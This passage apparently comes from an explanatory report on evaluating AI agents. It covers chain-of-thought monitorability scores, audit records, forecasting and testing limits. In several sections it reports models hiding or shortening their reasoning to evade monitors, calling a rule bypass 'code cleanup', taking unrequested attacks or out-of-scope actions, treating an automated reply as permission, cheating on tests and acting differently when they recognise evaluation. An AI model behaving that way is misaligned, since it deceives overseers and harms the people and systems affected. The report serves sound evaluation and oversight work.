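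Faithfulness also varies with the task, so a supplier's results on exam questions would reveal little about how faithfully its agent reports its reasoning when running pumps. A more relevant test would plant a hint that might occur on the job, such as a colleague's note that a sensor has been unreliable. A perfect score would show only that the model disclosed the influences the tester planted. A model that scores poorly may not have meant to deceive anyone. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, conclude from such tests only that the displayed reasoning is an unreliable audit record.

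### Scoring monitorability

OpenAI's 2025 evaluation suite, described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), tests whether a reader can correctly answer questions about a model's behavior from the record of its reasoning and actions. A model performs a task, a second model called the monitor answers a question about what the first one did, and the researchers compare the monitor's answer with the truth. There are three kinds of test. In intervention tests, the researchers change something, such as by adding a hint, and the monitor must judge whether the change influenced the result. Process tests use problems with few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and the monitor must identify the steps the model took. In outcome-property tests, the monitor must detect a property that the researchers can check independently, such as whether the model cheated on a programming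 task.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines the suite's score, g-mean², as the share of true cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80 of 100 cases of cheating and clears 90 of 100 honest runs scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no honest runs.

A good score can still leave reviewers with a lot of work. If the model cheats in 1% of 10,000 runs, this monitor will correctly flag 80 of them and wrongly flag 990 others, so only about 7% of its flags will be right. The score also depends on the monitor, so a developer could improve it just by using a better monitor. A drafter who uses the score for an improvement duty should therefore require the same monitor for the old and new models.

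Chance can inflate the results of intervention tests. Researchers usually discard questions where the hint has little effect, because those questions give the monitor little to detect. But if they use the same responses to choose the questions and to score them, they tend to keep questions where the effect looks large only by chance. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer that uses OpenAI's public tests, describes a remedy. The developer collects 30 responses with the intervention and 30 without, then uses separate responses for choosing and scoring.

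Some models can't be scored on every test. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applies the suite to a model that drafts many words at once instead of one by one. Its monitorability was similar to that of an ordinary Gemma model, but it did not misbehave in the one public outcome-property test, so there was no misconduct for a monitor to find. An assessor shouldn't count this result as a pass for monitorability, although it is good news about the model's behaviour.

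OpenAI has released many of the suite's datasets and some of its code, and has added results for several older models to those models' system cards. Some of the tests use private or restricted data, so outsiders can't repeat the whole suite. But the published results supply a baseline and a measure, two of the things that clause 4.1.1(a) lacks.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reported in a September 2026 system card that GPT-6 Astra was substantially less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra scored lower at most reasoning lengths when the monitor could read only the chain of thought, and generally scored lower when the monitor could see everything, including the model's actions. It scored higher when the monitor could see only actions and final answers.

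Most of the decline came from GPT-6 Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, more often empty, and more likely to omit the evidence that the monitor needed. It also seems to need written reasoning less. The UK AI Security Institute estimated how difficult a mathematics problem each model can solve half the time without writing any reasoning. This measure, called a time horizon, was 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the institute cautioned that the newer model may have seen some of the problems in training. The longer time horizon weakens the argument that difficult tasks force a model to show its reasoning, because fewer tasks are now difficult enough to require it.

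When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, much of the gap closed, but not all of it. On one set of health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted GPT-6 Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that appeared independent of that opinion. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, the newer model was less open about the opinion in its chain of thought but acknowledged it more often in its final answers. On some impossible programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra described a way around the rules as ordinary code cleanup, while GPT-5.6 Sol more explicitly called it bypassing a constraint.

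The higher scores for actions alone are less encouraging than they look, because OpenAI attributes some of them to errors by the monitor and one to GPT-6 Astra being worse at concealing a violation, rather than less inclined to conceal it. An average that included these gains would have hidden part of the decline.

If a law required every new model to be more monitorable than the last, GPT-6 Astra would fail if judged by its chain of thought or the full record, but pass if judged by its actions. The full record is the best measure for this purpose because OpenAI's own monitoring system uses it. The law should also specify the reasoning setting. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra scored lower on almost every test, partly because it wrote much less. Comparing models at equal length helps explain the decline, but it removes the effect of the brevity that makes GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor, and a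 customer needs to know how the model performs at the setting she uses.

OpenAI released the model despite its reduced monitorability because it respected security and safety limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol in alignment tests. This is a serious argument, since a well-behaved model gives a monitor less to catch. But researchers also read the chain of thought to judge whether a model behaves well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested, so reduced monitorability weakens the test evidence that OpenAI relies on.

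OpenAI promised not to accept a further decline "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not state the limit, so outsiders cannot tell when a model has reached it. This soon became a pressing problem, because in November GPT-6.2 Astra evaded chain-of-thought monitors better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts objected to GPT-6 Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass internal activity through the same layers repeatedly so that a model can do more computation before it writes anything. The experts feared that competitors would extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. They did not necessarily think that it had made GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor, and OpenAI is quite confident that the design does not explain the model's greater control over what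 it writes in its chain of thought. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

### Keeping the reasoning away from graders

Training can make a chain of thought less informative by rewarding how it reads. Suppose an automated grader lowers a model's score whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut. The model may learn to stop taking shortcuts, or only to stop mentioning them, and the grader can't distinguish these outcomes. Developers can reduce this risk by hiding the chain of thought from the grader, so that it scores only the answer and the actions.

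Hiding a model's written reasoning from the grader does not remove all the pressure on that reasoning to become less revealing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that if engineers read the reasoning to find cheating, repair the training tasks and train again, they may over several rounds favour models whose reasoning reveals less. A grader that marks only results also gives the model no reason to keep its reasoning readable.

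Avoiding direct grading of the chain of thought may not be enough to keep it monitorable. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant direct grading took place for GPT-6 Astra, yet the model became less monitorable and, over the course of training, gained more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought. The company is still investigating why. An assessor should ask a developer which graders, human or automated, could see the reasoning during training. She should give the reasoning less weight if any of them rewarded it for looking honest or tidy, but she needs the results of faithfulness and monitorability tests even if none did.

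### What a record of an agent should contain

Even a faithful chain of thought leaves out much of what a human overseer needs to know about an agent. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) call reasoning traces "necessary but insufficient" for explaining agents. A trace reports the model's reasoning, but what happens next may depend more on a tool's result, a stored memory or a retrieved document. For example, if a valve controller ignores a command to close, the agent may continue to reason sensibly from the false belief that the valve is closed.

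Chaduvula and colleagues studied how losing track of the current situation relates to failure in two sets of agent tasks, one involving airline bookings. An AI judge read the record of each run, without knowing whether the run had succeeded, and marked which rules of good conduct the agent had broken. Agents lost track of the situation 2.7 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones, and runs with this error were 49% less likely to succeed. These figures don't prove that the error caused the failures, since a hard task could lead to both. But the records showed what went wrong in a particular run, while methods that rank inputs by importance, such as Shapley values, could not do so reliably.

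The international guidance on agents published in Singapore in 2026 distinguishes between the auditability and legibility of such records. Auditability requires that someone can reconstruct what an agent did, while legibility requires that people can understand it, including the agent's plan, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning. A log of ten thousand commands could be auditable without being legible. This sense of legibility is broader than the one Emmons and colleagues score, because it covers all of the agent's work. Under the guidance, developers are responsible for building readable explanations, and the organizations that use agents are responsible for choosing which decisions an agent should flag as they happen.

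Syed and colleagues expect compliance with explanation rules to depend more on reconstructing an agent's inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes than on showing its chain of thought. The record should include the agent's instructions, anything it read or remembered, and its plan, so that a reader can see where it departed from the plan. The software around the agent should log tool calls and their results, because the agent's own account of them may be wrong. For approvals, the record should include what the approver saw as well as what they decided, because approval fatigue can make a sign-off almost meaningless. The record of the outcome should come from a separate check rather than the agent's statement that it has finished.

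To combine these items, Chaduvula and colleagues propose a Minimal Explanation Packet, which consists of the explanation itself, the context it came from, and evidence that it is correct. The Singapore guidance presents the packet as one way to standardise what a sufficient explanation contains. For one night at the water company, it might look like this:

| Part | Item | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Plan | Confirm the pressure drop on a second sensor, check the flow, then isolate any burst |
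| Explanation | Stated reason | "Both sensors and the flow meter indicate a burst. Close valve 12." |
| Context | Inputs | Standing instructions: keep pressure between 3 and 4 bar; get approval before closing a valve. At 02:14, sensor A reads 2.1 bar |
| Context | Tool calls | 02:15: flow meter reads 48 litres a second (usual figure: 20). 02:16: agent requests closure. 02:19: valve 12 closes |
| Context | Approval | Duty engineer approves at 02:18 after seeing the stated reason but not the tool log |
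| Context | Outcome | 02:30: sensor A reads 3.3 bar. 04:05: repair crew finds a burst pipe |
| Verification | Rules | Agent obtained approval before closing the valve |
| Verification | Reason against log | Mismatch: agent never read sensor B |
| Verification | Simulated replay | With flow set to its usual level, agent still asks to close the valve in 9 of 10 runs |

The agent was right about the burst, so a report of the outcome alone would have raised no concern. The packet shows that part of its stated reason was false and that the engineer relied on that part. The replay also suggests that the flow reading had little influence on the decision, so a faulty pressure sensor could lead the agent to cut off a street when there is no burst. The company can block any request to close a valve until the agent has read both sensors, and add the tool log to the approval screen.

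An AI model that summarises the raw log into a packet may introduce errors. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) proposes a structured report between the log and the explanation for users, so that a reviewer can trace a claim back and find where the agent's behaviour did not match the information it had. A water company could use this method to check a sample of its packets against the logs.

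### Good, poor and missing records

If a record is readable and complete, agrees with the logs, and passes tests in which changing a stated reason changes the decision, an assessor may conclude that the stated reasons probably influenced the decisions she examined. She can extend this conclusion to similar tasks that are hard enough to need written reasoning. She can't conclude that no other reason influenced the decisions, or that a new model from the same developer will reveal its reasoning as fully. Reasoning that reveals misconduct gives her good grounds to investigate, but reasoning that shows none should reassure her only to the extent that the monitor reliably detects known misconduct.

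If a system's written reasoning contradicts the logs, skips steps or is hard to follow, it is an unreliable explanation. This is a failure of interpretability, but the system may still be behaving well, so an assessor should rely on its actions and outcomes instead. These may be enough to identify highly destructive acts, since OpenAI found that a monitor could often recognise many of them without seeing the system's reasoning. Subtle faults are harder to identify from actions, such as whether a model did poor work on purpose or by mistake.

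If the reasoning is missing, a reviewer first has to find out why. The task may have been too easy to need any, the developer may be withholding the text, or the service may have failed to deliver it. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra on long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing. No one can claim to be monitoring reasoning that is missing, though its absence is not evidence of misconduct. If an agent controlling a company's pumps closes a valve and leaves only a command in the log, the company can show what the agent did but not why. It should require an engineer to confirm the cause independently before the agent may repeat the action.

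## Assessing how predictable a system is

Even if the pump agent leaves no readable reasoning, the water company can have someone forecast what it will do and count how often the forecasts are correct. This requires no access to the model's internals and no trust in anything it writes. However, the company has to decide what to forecast, because a model can be predictable in one respect and erratic in another.

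*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) began a research programme on this subject. It defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate "key validity indicators", meaning measurable results such as success and safety. People often don't need to forecast everything a system does. A company that asks a model for a marketing speech may want surprising wording, but it needs to know that the speech will follow the outline and contain nothing offensive.

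The paper describes six hypothetical self-driving systems with the same average score, 62.5%. One does worse as roads become more winding and another as fog thickens, so a passenger can check the map or the weather before deciding whether to set off. The performance of two more depends on both conditions in a fairly simple way. Any pattern in the last two is too complicated to capture in a simple formula. The average alone is not enough to distinguish a car that is safe on straight roads from one that might fail anywhere.

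The paper puts predictability ahead of performance, which makes sense if somebody can take over the cases the system would get wrong. Suppose one pump agent handles 90% of incidents correctly but fails without any pattern, while another handles 80% and fails only on burst mains. The company can assign burst mains to its engineer and let the second agent handle the rest unsupervised. With the first agent, the engineer has to supervise every incident. But if no engineer is available, the first agent is probably the better choice.

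*PredictaBoard* (2025) adds the forecaster's resources to the definition. It expresses predictability as p(V at time t + h | H up to t), the probability of a valid result at a later time given the history so far. Unpredictability is the smallest average error any forecaster could achieve with given resources. A supplier with a data centre may find an agent fairly predictable even if an engineer with a laptop doesn't, so a requirement should specify whose forecasts are used to judge predictability.

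It should also specify which of these four forecasts it means:

| What is forecast | Method | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities of a model not yet trained | Extend the trend from smaller or earlier models | Gap between forecast and result |
| Success on a particular task | Relate the task's demands to past successes and failures | Calibration, and how well forecasts separate successes from failures |
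| Consistency | Repeat and reword the same request | Share of requests on which every attempt succeeds |
| Rare harmful behaviour | Run many tests, or extrapolate from near-failures | Upper bound on the failure rate |

### Abilities of a model not yet trained

Developers want to know what a large model will be able to do before they pay to train it. They train several small models and plot each one's error in predicting text against the computing power that went into it. The points usually lie close to a curve of this form:

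error = A × C^(−b) + E

C is the computing power, A and b describe how the error falls as C grows, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited computing power. Developers extend the curve to forecast the large model's error. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately forecast GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power.

A regulator can't tell from this error whether the model will be able to break into a computer network. To forecast a specific ability, assessors extend trends in test results or rely on expert judgement, and both can be badly wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2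 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time, so assessors could not have predicted the later model's success from the older model's success rate.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router made the test easier than AISI had planned by giving the models a better starting position. No human defenders responded to the attack, and the models' own safeguards were off. AISI's forecast presumably concerned the network it meant to build, so it is hard to say how wrong the forecast was. But AISI treats the results as a minimum, because a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve them.

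A single miss is little evidence about a forecaster's skill. If AISI had given a model a 5% chance of succeeding and the model had succeeded, the forecast could still have been reasonable. But if an institute makes twenty unrelated forecasts at 5%, it should expect about one of the events to happen. If six happen, its forecasts are clearly too confident. Forecasters should therefore publish probabilities in advance and keep a record of the results.

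### Success on a particular task

Suppose a supplier gives each of 200 pump tasks a 90% chance of success, and the agent completes 150 of them. Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, is poor here because only 75% of the tasks succeeded. The company prepared for 20 failures and got 50. Bad luck is a very unlikely explanation, because if the forecasts had been right, between about 172 and 188 tasks would have succeeded in 95% of such trials.

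To score a larger set of forecasts, an assessor groups them by stated probability, finds the gap in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups. If the supplier also gave 300 other tasks a 60% chance and 180 succeeded, that group has no gap. The calibration error for all 500 tasks is then:

(200 × 0.15 + 300 × 0) / 500 = 0.06

A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing which tasks are likely to fail. A supplier that knew only the average success rate could forecast 75% for each of the 200 tasks and have no calibration error. Another forecaster might give 150 of the tasks a 90% chance of success and the other 50 a 30% chance. If 135 of the first group and 15 of the second succeed, she is equally well calibrated, and the company can use her forecasts to decide which tasks its engineer should watch.

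The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. It rewards both calibration and the ability to separate likely successes from likely failures. The supplier's original forecasts score 0.21, the flat 75% forecast scores 0.19, and the forecasts that separate the tasks score 0.12.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) presents a way to make such forecasts for language models. It defines 18 scales for what a task demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and how unusual the task is. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or above. A language model used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and the researchers checked its ratings against human ones.

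Zhou and colleagues ran 15 language models on the questions and estimated each model's ability on every scale. A model's ability score is the difficulty level at which it has a 50% chance of success, according to *ADeLe*, an account from Microsoft, one of the institutions involved. The scores can help explain a model's performance on a task as well as predict it. In their example, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its ability on the second scale is too low.

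For more precise forecasts, the researchers trained a simple statistical program for each language model. The program used a question's 18 ratings, and a rating of how hard the answer was to guess, to estimate the probability that the model would succeed. They tested it on new questions from familiar tasks, then on types of task and finally entire benchmarks that they had kept out of its training. For comparison, they trained a language model to forecast success directly from the text of each question.

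They used a statistic called AUROC to measure how well the forecasts separated successes from failures. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. A forecaster who gives every question the model's average score gets 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

| Questions | AUROC, general scales | AUROC, trained language model | Calibration error, general scales |
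|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.04 |

These are good results for a method that takes seconds to train and whose inputs a person can read. But an AUROC of 0.75 means that the forecasts put one pair in four in the wrong order. Between familiar tasks and new benchmarks, the AUROC also fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model and one of the most capable models in the study, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks contained too few very hard questions to show where the strongest models fail. If so, forecasting the failures of each new generation of models will require harder questions.

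Microsoft says the method predicts success on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. That figure looks like the AUROC for these models on familiar tasks, which is not the share of forecasts that come true. A company that buys forecasts should ask what a percentage measures and how new the test questions were.

A version of the work appeared in *Nature* in 2026. The *ADELE technical blog* explains that the abilities were chosen in advance, not derived statistically from the results of many models. This would help a regulator who wants a stable baseline, because a model's scores don't change when other models are added. *Scales++* (2025) uses the same kind of ratings to choose smaller sets of test questions, which could make it cheaper to test every successor.

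The scales are less useful for the pump agent. The study covered questions with gradable answers and left out robotics and tendencies such as willingness to break rules. A water company would have to write its own scales, perhaps for how many sensors disagree or how soon a reservoir will run dry, and check that they predict the agent's failures.

### Consistency across repeated and reworded requests

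Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of runs. The first has an 80% chance on every task, so if it attempts a task five times, all five attempts succeed only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The second always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, so all five attempts succeed on 80% of tasks. The second is easier to use reliably because an operator would soon learn which tasks not to give it, whereas the first could fail on any task.

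AI Verify's repeatability check would reveal this difference, but it uses identical inputs, and people rarely phrase a request the same way twice. A tester might write "Please close valve 12", while an engineer types "shut 12 now". AISI reported in April 2026 that a user's phrasing affects how much a model tells them what they want to hear. An engineer who asks "It's just the sensor again, isn't it?" may therefore get a different diagnosis from one who asks what is wrong. Assessors should collect wordings from the people who will use the system, and report the success rate for the worst wording as well as the average.

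Evaluators should count successes as well as matching answers, because an agent that misreads a sensor the same way every time is perfectly consistent but wrong. Developers can make an agent's repeated answers nearly identical by having it always pick the most probable next piece of text, but this does little to make it handle different wordings equally well.

Even a success rate may be misleading. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its tests of cyber capability, so an assessor needs to read some of the successful runs. AISI has also shown that agents score differently when testers let them use more computing. A forecast based on tests with a low computing limit may not apply to a customer whose limit is higher.

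### Rare harmful behaviour

If a supplier runs 3,000 independent tests of its agent and sees no dangerous failure, an assessor can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 0.1%. For a failure rate of p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^3,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. More generally, after n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the "rule of three".

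At a million uses a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 failures a day. The real number may be zero, but the tests can't rule out 1,000. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the supplier would need to run about three million tests without a failure.

Even these figures assume that the tests resemble real use and that the supplier notices every failure. If its monitor detects only 80% of failures, the bound rises to about 0.125%. More tests of the same kind would not cover unfamiliar situations or failures that arise when many agents interact. There are also theoretical limits on what testing can establish.

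In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, found a way to learn more from tests in which nothing goes wrong. A model that refuses a harmful request once may comply if someone asks a thousand times. Instead of recording a single yes or no, the researchers therefore estimated each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the request produces the unwanted behaviour. The highest of these probabilities tend to rise in a regular way as the number of requests grows.

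The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). It then takes the ten highest scores, fits a straight line relating each one to the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher, and extends the line to the number of requests expected in real use. Extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood, gives some reason to expect a straight line.

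For example, suppose the riskiest request in a hundred has a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in a thousand has a 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) chance. If the scores lie on a straight line, each tenfold increase in requests multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here three-quarters. The exponent would then be −2.25 for 10,000 requests and about −1.69 for 100,000, so the riskiest request in 100,000 would have about a 1 in 50 chance. Even a supplier that had seen no failures in a thousand requests could therefore forecast that someone will eventually find a request that produces the behaviour quite often.

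Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from up to 1,000 requests and compared them with results from up to 90,000. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler statistical method did so 72% of the time. The method also did well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, though a model's answers may not match what it would do as an agent.

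If a forecast is off by a factor of ten, a predicted failure rate of one in 1,000 could really be one in 100, and a company might accept the first risk but not the second. Jones and colleagues also drew their test requests and their simulated real-world requests from the same source, so they didn't study what happens when users change their behaviour, as attackers usually do. They suggest updating the forecasts with data from actual use, which would also show how close a model is coming to a failure.

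Assessors could search deliberately for requests that make a model fail. Finding one proves that the model can fail, but it may be a request that no customer would ever type. If assessors find none, they may still have missed requests that would make the model fail. Only a test on a representative sample of requests can estimate how often failures will happen.

### Long tasks and METR's reliability gap

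Small error rates compound when an agent takes many steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, a task that needs all 100 steps to succeed will be completed in only 37% of attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰). For the task to succeed 90% of the time, each step could fail only about once in 950 attempts.

Steps are rarely independent, however. An agent that makes errors on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten of them has an effective failure rate of 0.1% a step and completes about 90% of 100-step tasks. Errors may also cluster. An agent that wrongly treats a valve as closed may make ten mistakes in one 100-step run and none in the next nine. Its success rate per step would still average 99%, but it would complete 90% of the runs without error. An agent could also get worse as a task goes on, in which case short tests would overstate its reliability. Assessors should therefore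 measure success on complete tasks of realistic length instead of multiplying the success rates of single steps.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures how their success rate falls as tasks get longer. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has an agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the agent's success rate against the human times. The agent's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths, in human working time, at which it succeeds 50% and 80% of the time.

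In late 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, meaning it would succeed about half the time on tasks that take human experts that long. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the estimates were 2 hours 42 minutes and 32 minutes. Opus 4.5 could finish longer tasks, but a customer who needed an 80% success rate had no reason to trust it with longer tasks than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR has since revised its tasks and methods, and newer models do better, so these figures illustrate the gap between the two horizons rather than current abilities. The estimates were also uncertain. The 95% range for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from under two hours to over twenty.

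The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is too large for compounding alone to explain. If an agent had the same chance of failing in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, because log 0.8 / log 0.5 is about 0.32. For Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes, more than three times METR's estimate. Opus 4.5 must therefore have failed a good number of fairly short tasks, so keeping tasks short wouldn't be enough to protect a customer, who would also need to know which kinds of short task it failed.

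A water company would want an agent that succeeds far more than 80% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent completes at least 99% of tasks of a given kind takes 299 runs without a failure. If each run lasts hours, the testing may cost more than the company saves by using the agent.

### A successor that did worse

Forecasts of how one model will behave can be a poor guide to the model that replaces it. AISI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, published in September 2026, is an example. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often each model completed an unrequested attack on software outside the scope of its task. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5, an older model, in none.

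AISI ran the tests in a simulation, so the models touched no live systems. It used a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra and switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity. The percentages therefore measure what the models tended to do when they had the opportunity and no outside barrier, not how often customers will see an attack.

GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. After AISI revised the instructions to confine the task to certain local systems, the model still occasionally completed an attack. An operator can't assume that clearer instructions will solve the problem, or that an agent that asks for permission will wait for a real answer.

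OpenAI reached a more favourable conclusion from a simulation based on its own internal coding tasks. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the software security company Socket, reports that GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. But GPT-6 Astra received more flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for login credentials.

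The two results can be roughly combined. OpenAI's figures come to about 630 serious flags per million tasks for GPT-6 Astra and 1,350 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody has measured how often real tasks offer an opportunity like the one in AISI's simulation, but suppose one in 10,000 does. Without safeguards, GPT-6 Astra would then complete about 29 unrequested attacks per million tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol about six. The newer model would cause 720 fewer flags and 23 more attacks. Whether that is an improvement depends on the true rate of such opportunities and on how much harm the flagged behavior and the attacks would each do.

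Agents have also acted outside their permitted scope on live systems. In a routine cyber test that AISI reported in 2026, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled. All the runs used one challenge, so the rate can't be applied to other work, but the incident makes it harder to dismiss the behaviour as a product of simulation.

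AISI considers information from past incidents valuable for assessing models. Assessors can turn each known failure into a test for every successor model, as aviation authorities do with accidents. These tests would not reveal kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown, and AISI describes detecting those as an urgent and open problem.

### When a model recognises a test

All the forecasts above assume that a model behaves the same way in use as in tests. Evaluation awareness weakens that assumption, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. In 71% of runs of the blackmail scenario described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested, and it behaved worse when researchers suppressed the components linked to that recognition.

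An assessor can learn much less from a clean result when the model recognises some of the tests. Suppose a model recognises 71% of 3,000 tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 870 are evidence of how it behaves when it believes the situation is real. If it has no failures in those either, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.34% instead of 0.1%, or 3,400 failures a day at a million daily uses. The true bound could be higher, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

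A model that recognizes a simulation may behave worse, because it might treat an attack as a harmless exercise and do something it would refuse to do in reality. AISI named this kind of awareness as the main limitation of its comparison, and said only that it was "possible" GPT-6 Astra would attempt the same thing outside a simulation. The rates outside a simulation could be higher or lower than 29.2% and 6.3%.

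Assessors can start by counting how often recognizing a test seems to affect a model's result. OpenAI checks whether a model's chain of thought discusses how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, and separately counts the cases in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the test. The second count matters more for a forecast, because a model's chain of thought may raise the possibility of a test without changing the model's behavior. Both counts depend on such reasoning appearing in the chain of thought, and GPT-6 Astra reveals less of its reasoning than its predecessor.

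Evaluators can also make tests harder to recognise by building them from real tasks, as OpenAI did with its coding work, or from real incidents, but this is difficult. In April 2026, AISI described putting an open-source agent in a closed test environment and taking steps to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

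Tests built after a model's training are also better evidence than tests the developer had during training, since the developer may have adjusted the model until it passed those tests. OpenAI revised its report on GPT-6 Astra six days after release to clarify which of its alignment tests were built after training. It added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

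Researchers with access to a model's internals can suppress its recognition of tests, as in the blackmail experiment, and see whether its behaviour changes. A customer who rents the model can't do this, but can compare the model's behaviour in tests and in real use. The water company could run unannounced drills through the same sensors and message channels as a real emergency, and record the results of drills and emergencies separately. If the agent closes the right valve in 98 of 100 drills but only 45 of 50 real bursts, the company should base its forecasts on the real bursts until it finds out why the results differ.

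## What cannot be shown about a system, in theory and in practice

Tests and drills can give the water company a rough idea of how often its pump agent fails. A regulator may want more, such as proof that the agent will never cut off the hospital, or a complete and correct account of how it makes decisions. No method can meet some of these demands for every system, and meeting others would take far too long. But each of these limits depends on assumptions, and a regulator who knows them can often ask for something slightly different that a developer can supply.

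### No checker works for every program

Suppose a company sells a perfect checker. It reads the code of any program and always gives the right answer: "safe" if the program will never do a certain forbidden thing, such as deleting an alarm log, and "unsafe" if it eventually will. A sceptic can defeat the checker with a program that follows three instructions:

1. Run the checker on this program's own code.
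2. If the answer is "safe", delete the alarm log.
3. If the answer is "unsafe", stop without doing anything.

Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever delete a log. A program could run that checker on its own code, then delete the log if the answer is "safe" and never delete it if the answer is "unsafe". Either answer would be wrong, so a perfect checker can't exist. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use the same argument against a checker for AI models in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They point out that a program can get its own code by copying it from the computer's memory.

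A question is undecidable if no procedure can answer it correctly, in a finite time, for every case. The classic example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever finish. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply it to AI. They turn any program into a new one that runs the original in isolation and then harms people if, and only if, the original finishes. A perfect test for harm would therefore also solve the halting problem. They conclude that strict containment of a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, is impossible in principle.

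In 1953, Henry Rice proved that no general method can determine whether what a program computes has a given property, unless the property holds for every program or for none. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies this theorem to whether an advanced AI system is aligned. The theorem doesn't cover how a program is written. An inspector can check whether the code contains an instruction to close a valve, but she has no general way to find out whether the program will ever reach that instruction.

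A program can be hard to certify even if it doesn't involve the checker. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) describes a program that searches the even numbers for one that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden only if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been trying to settle since 1742. The program passed every test, with tests running for up to a million steps.

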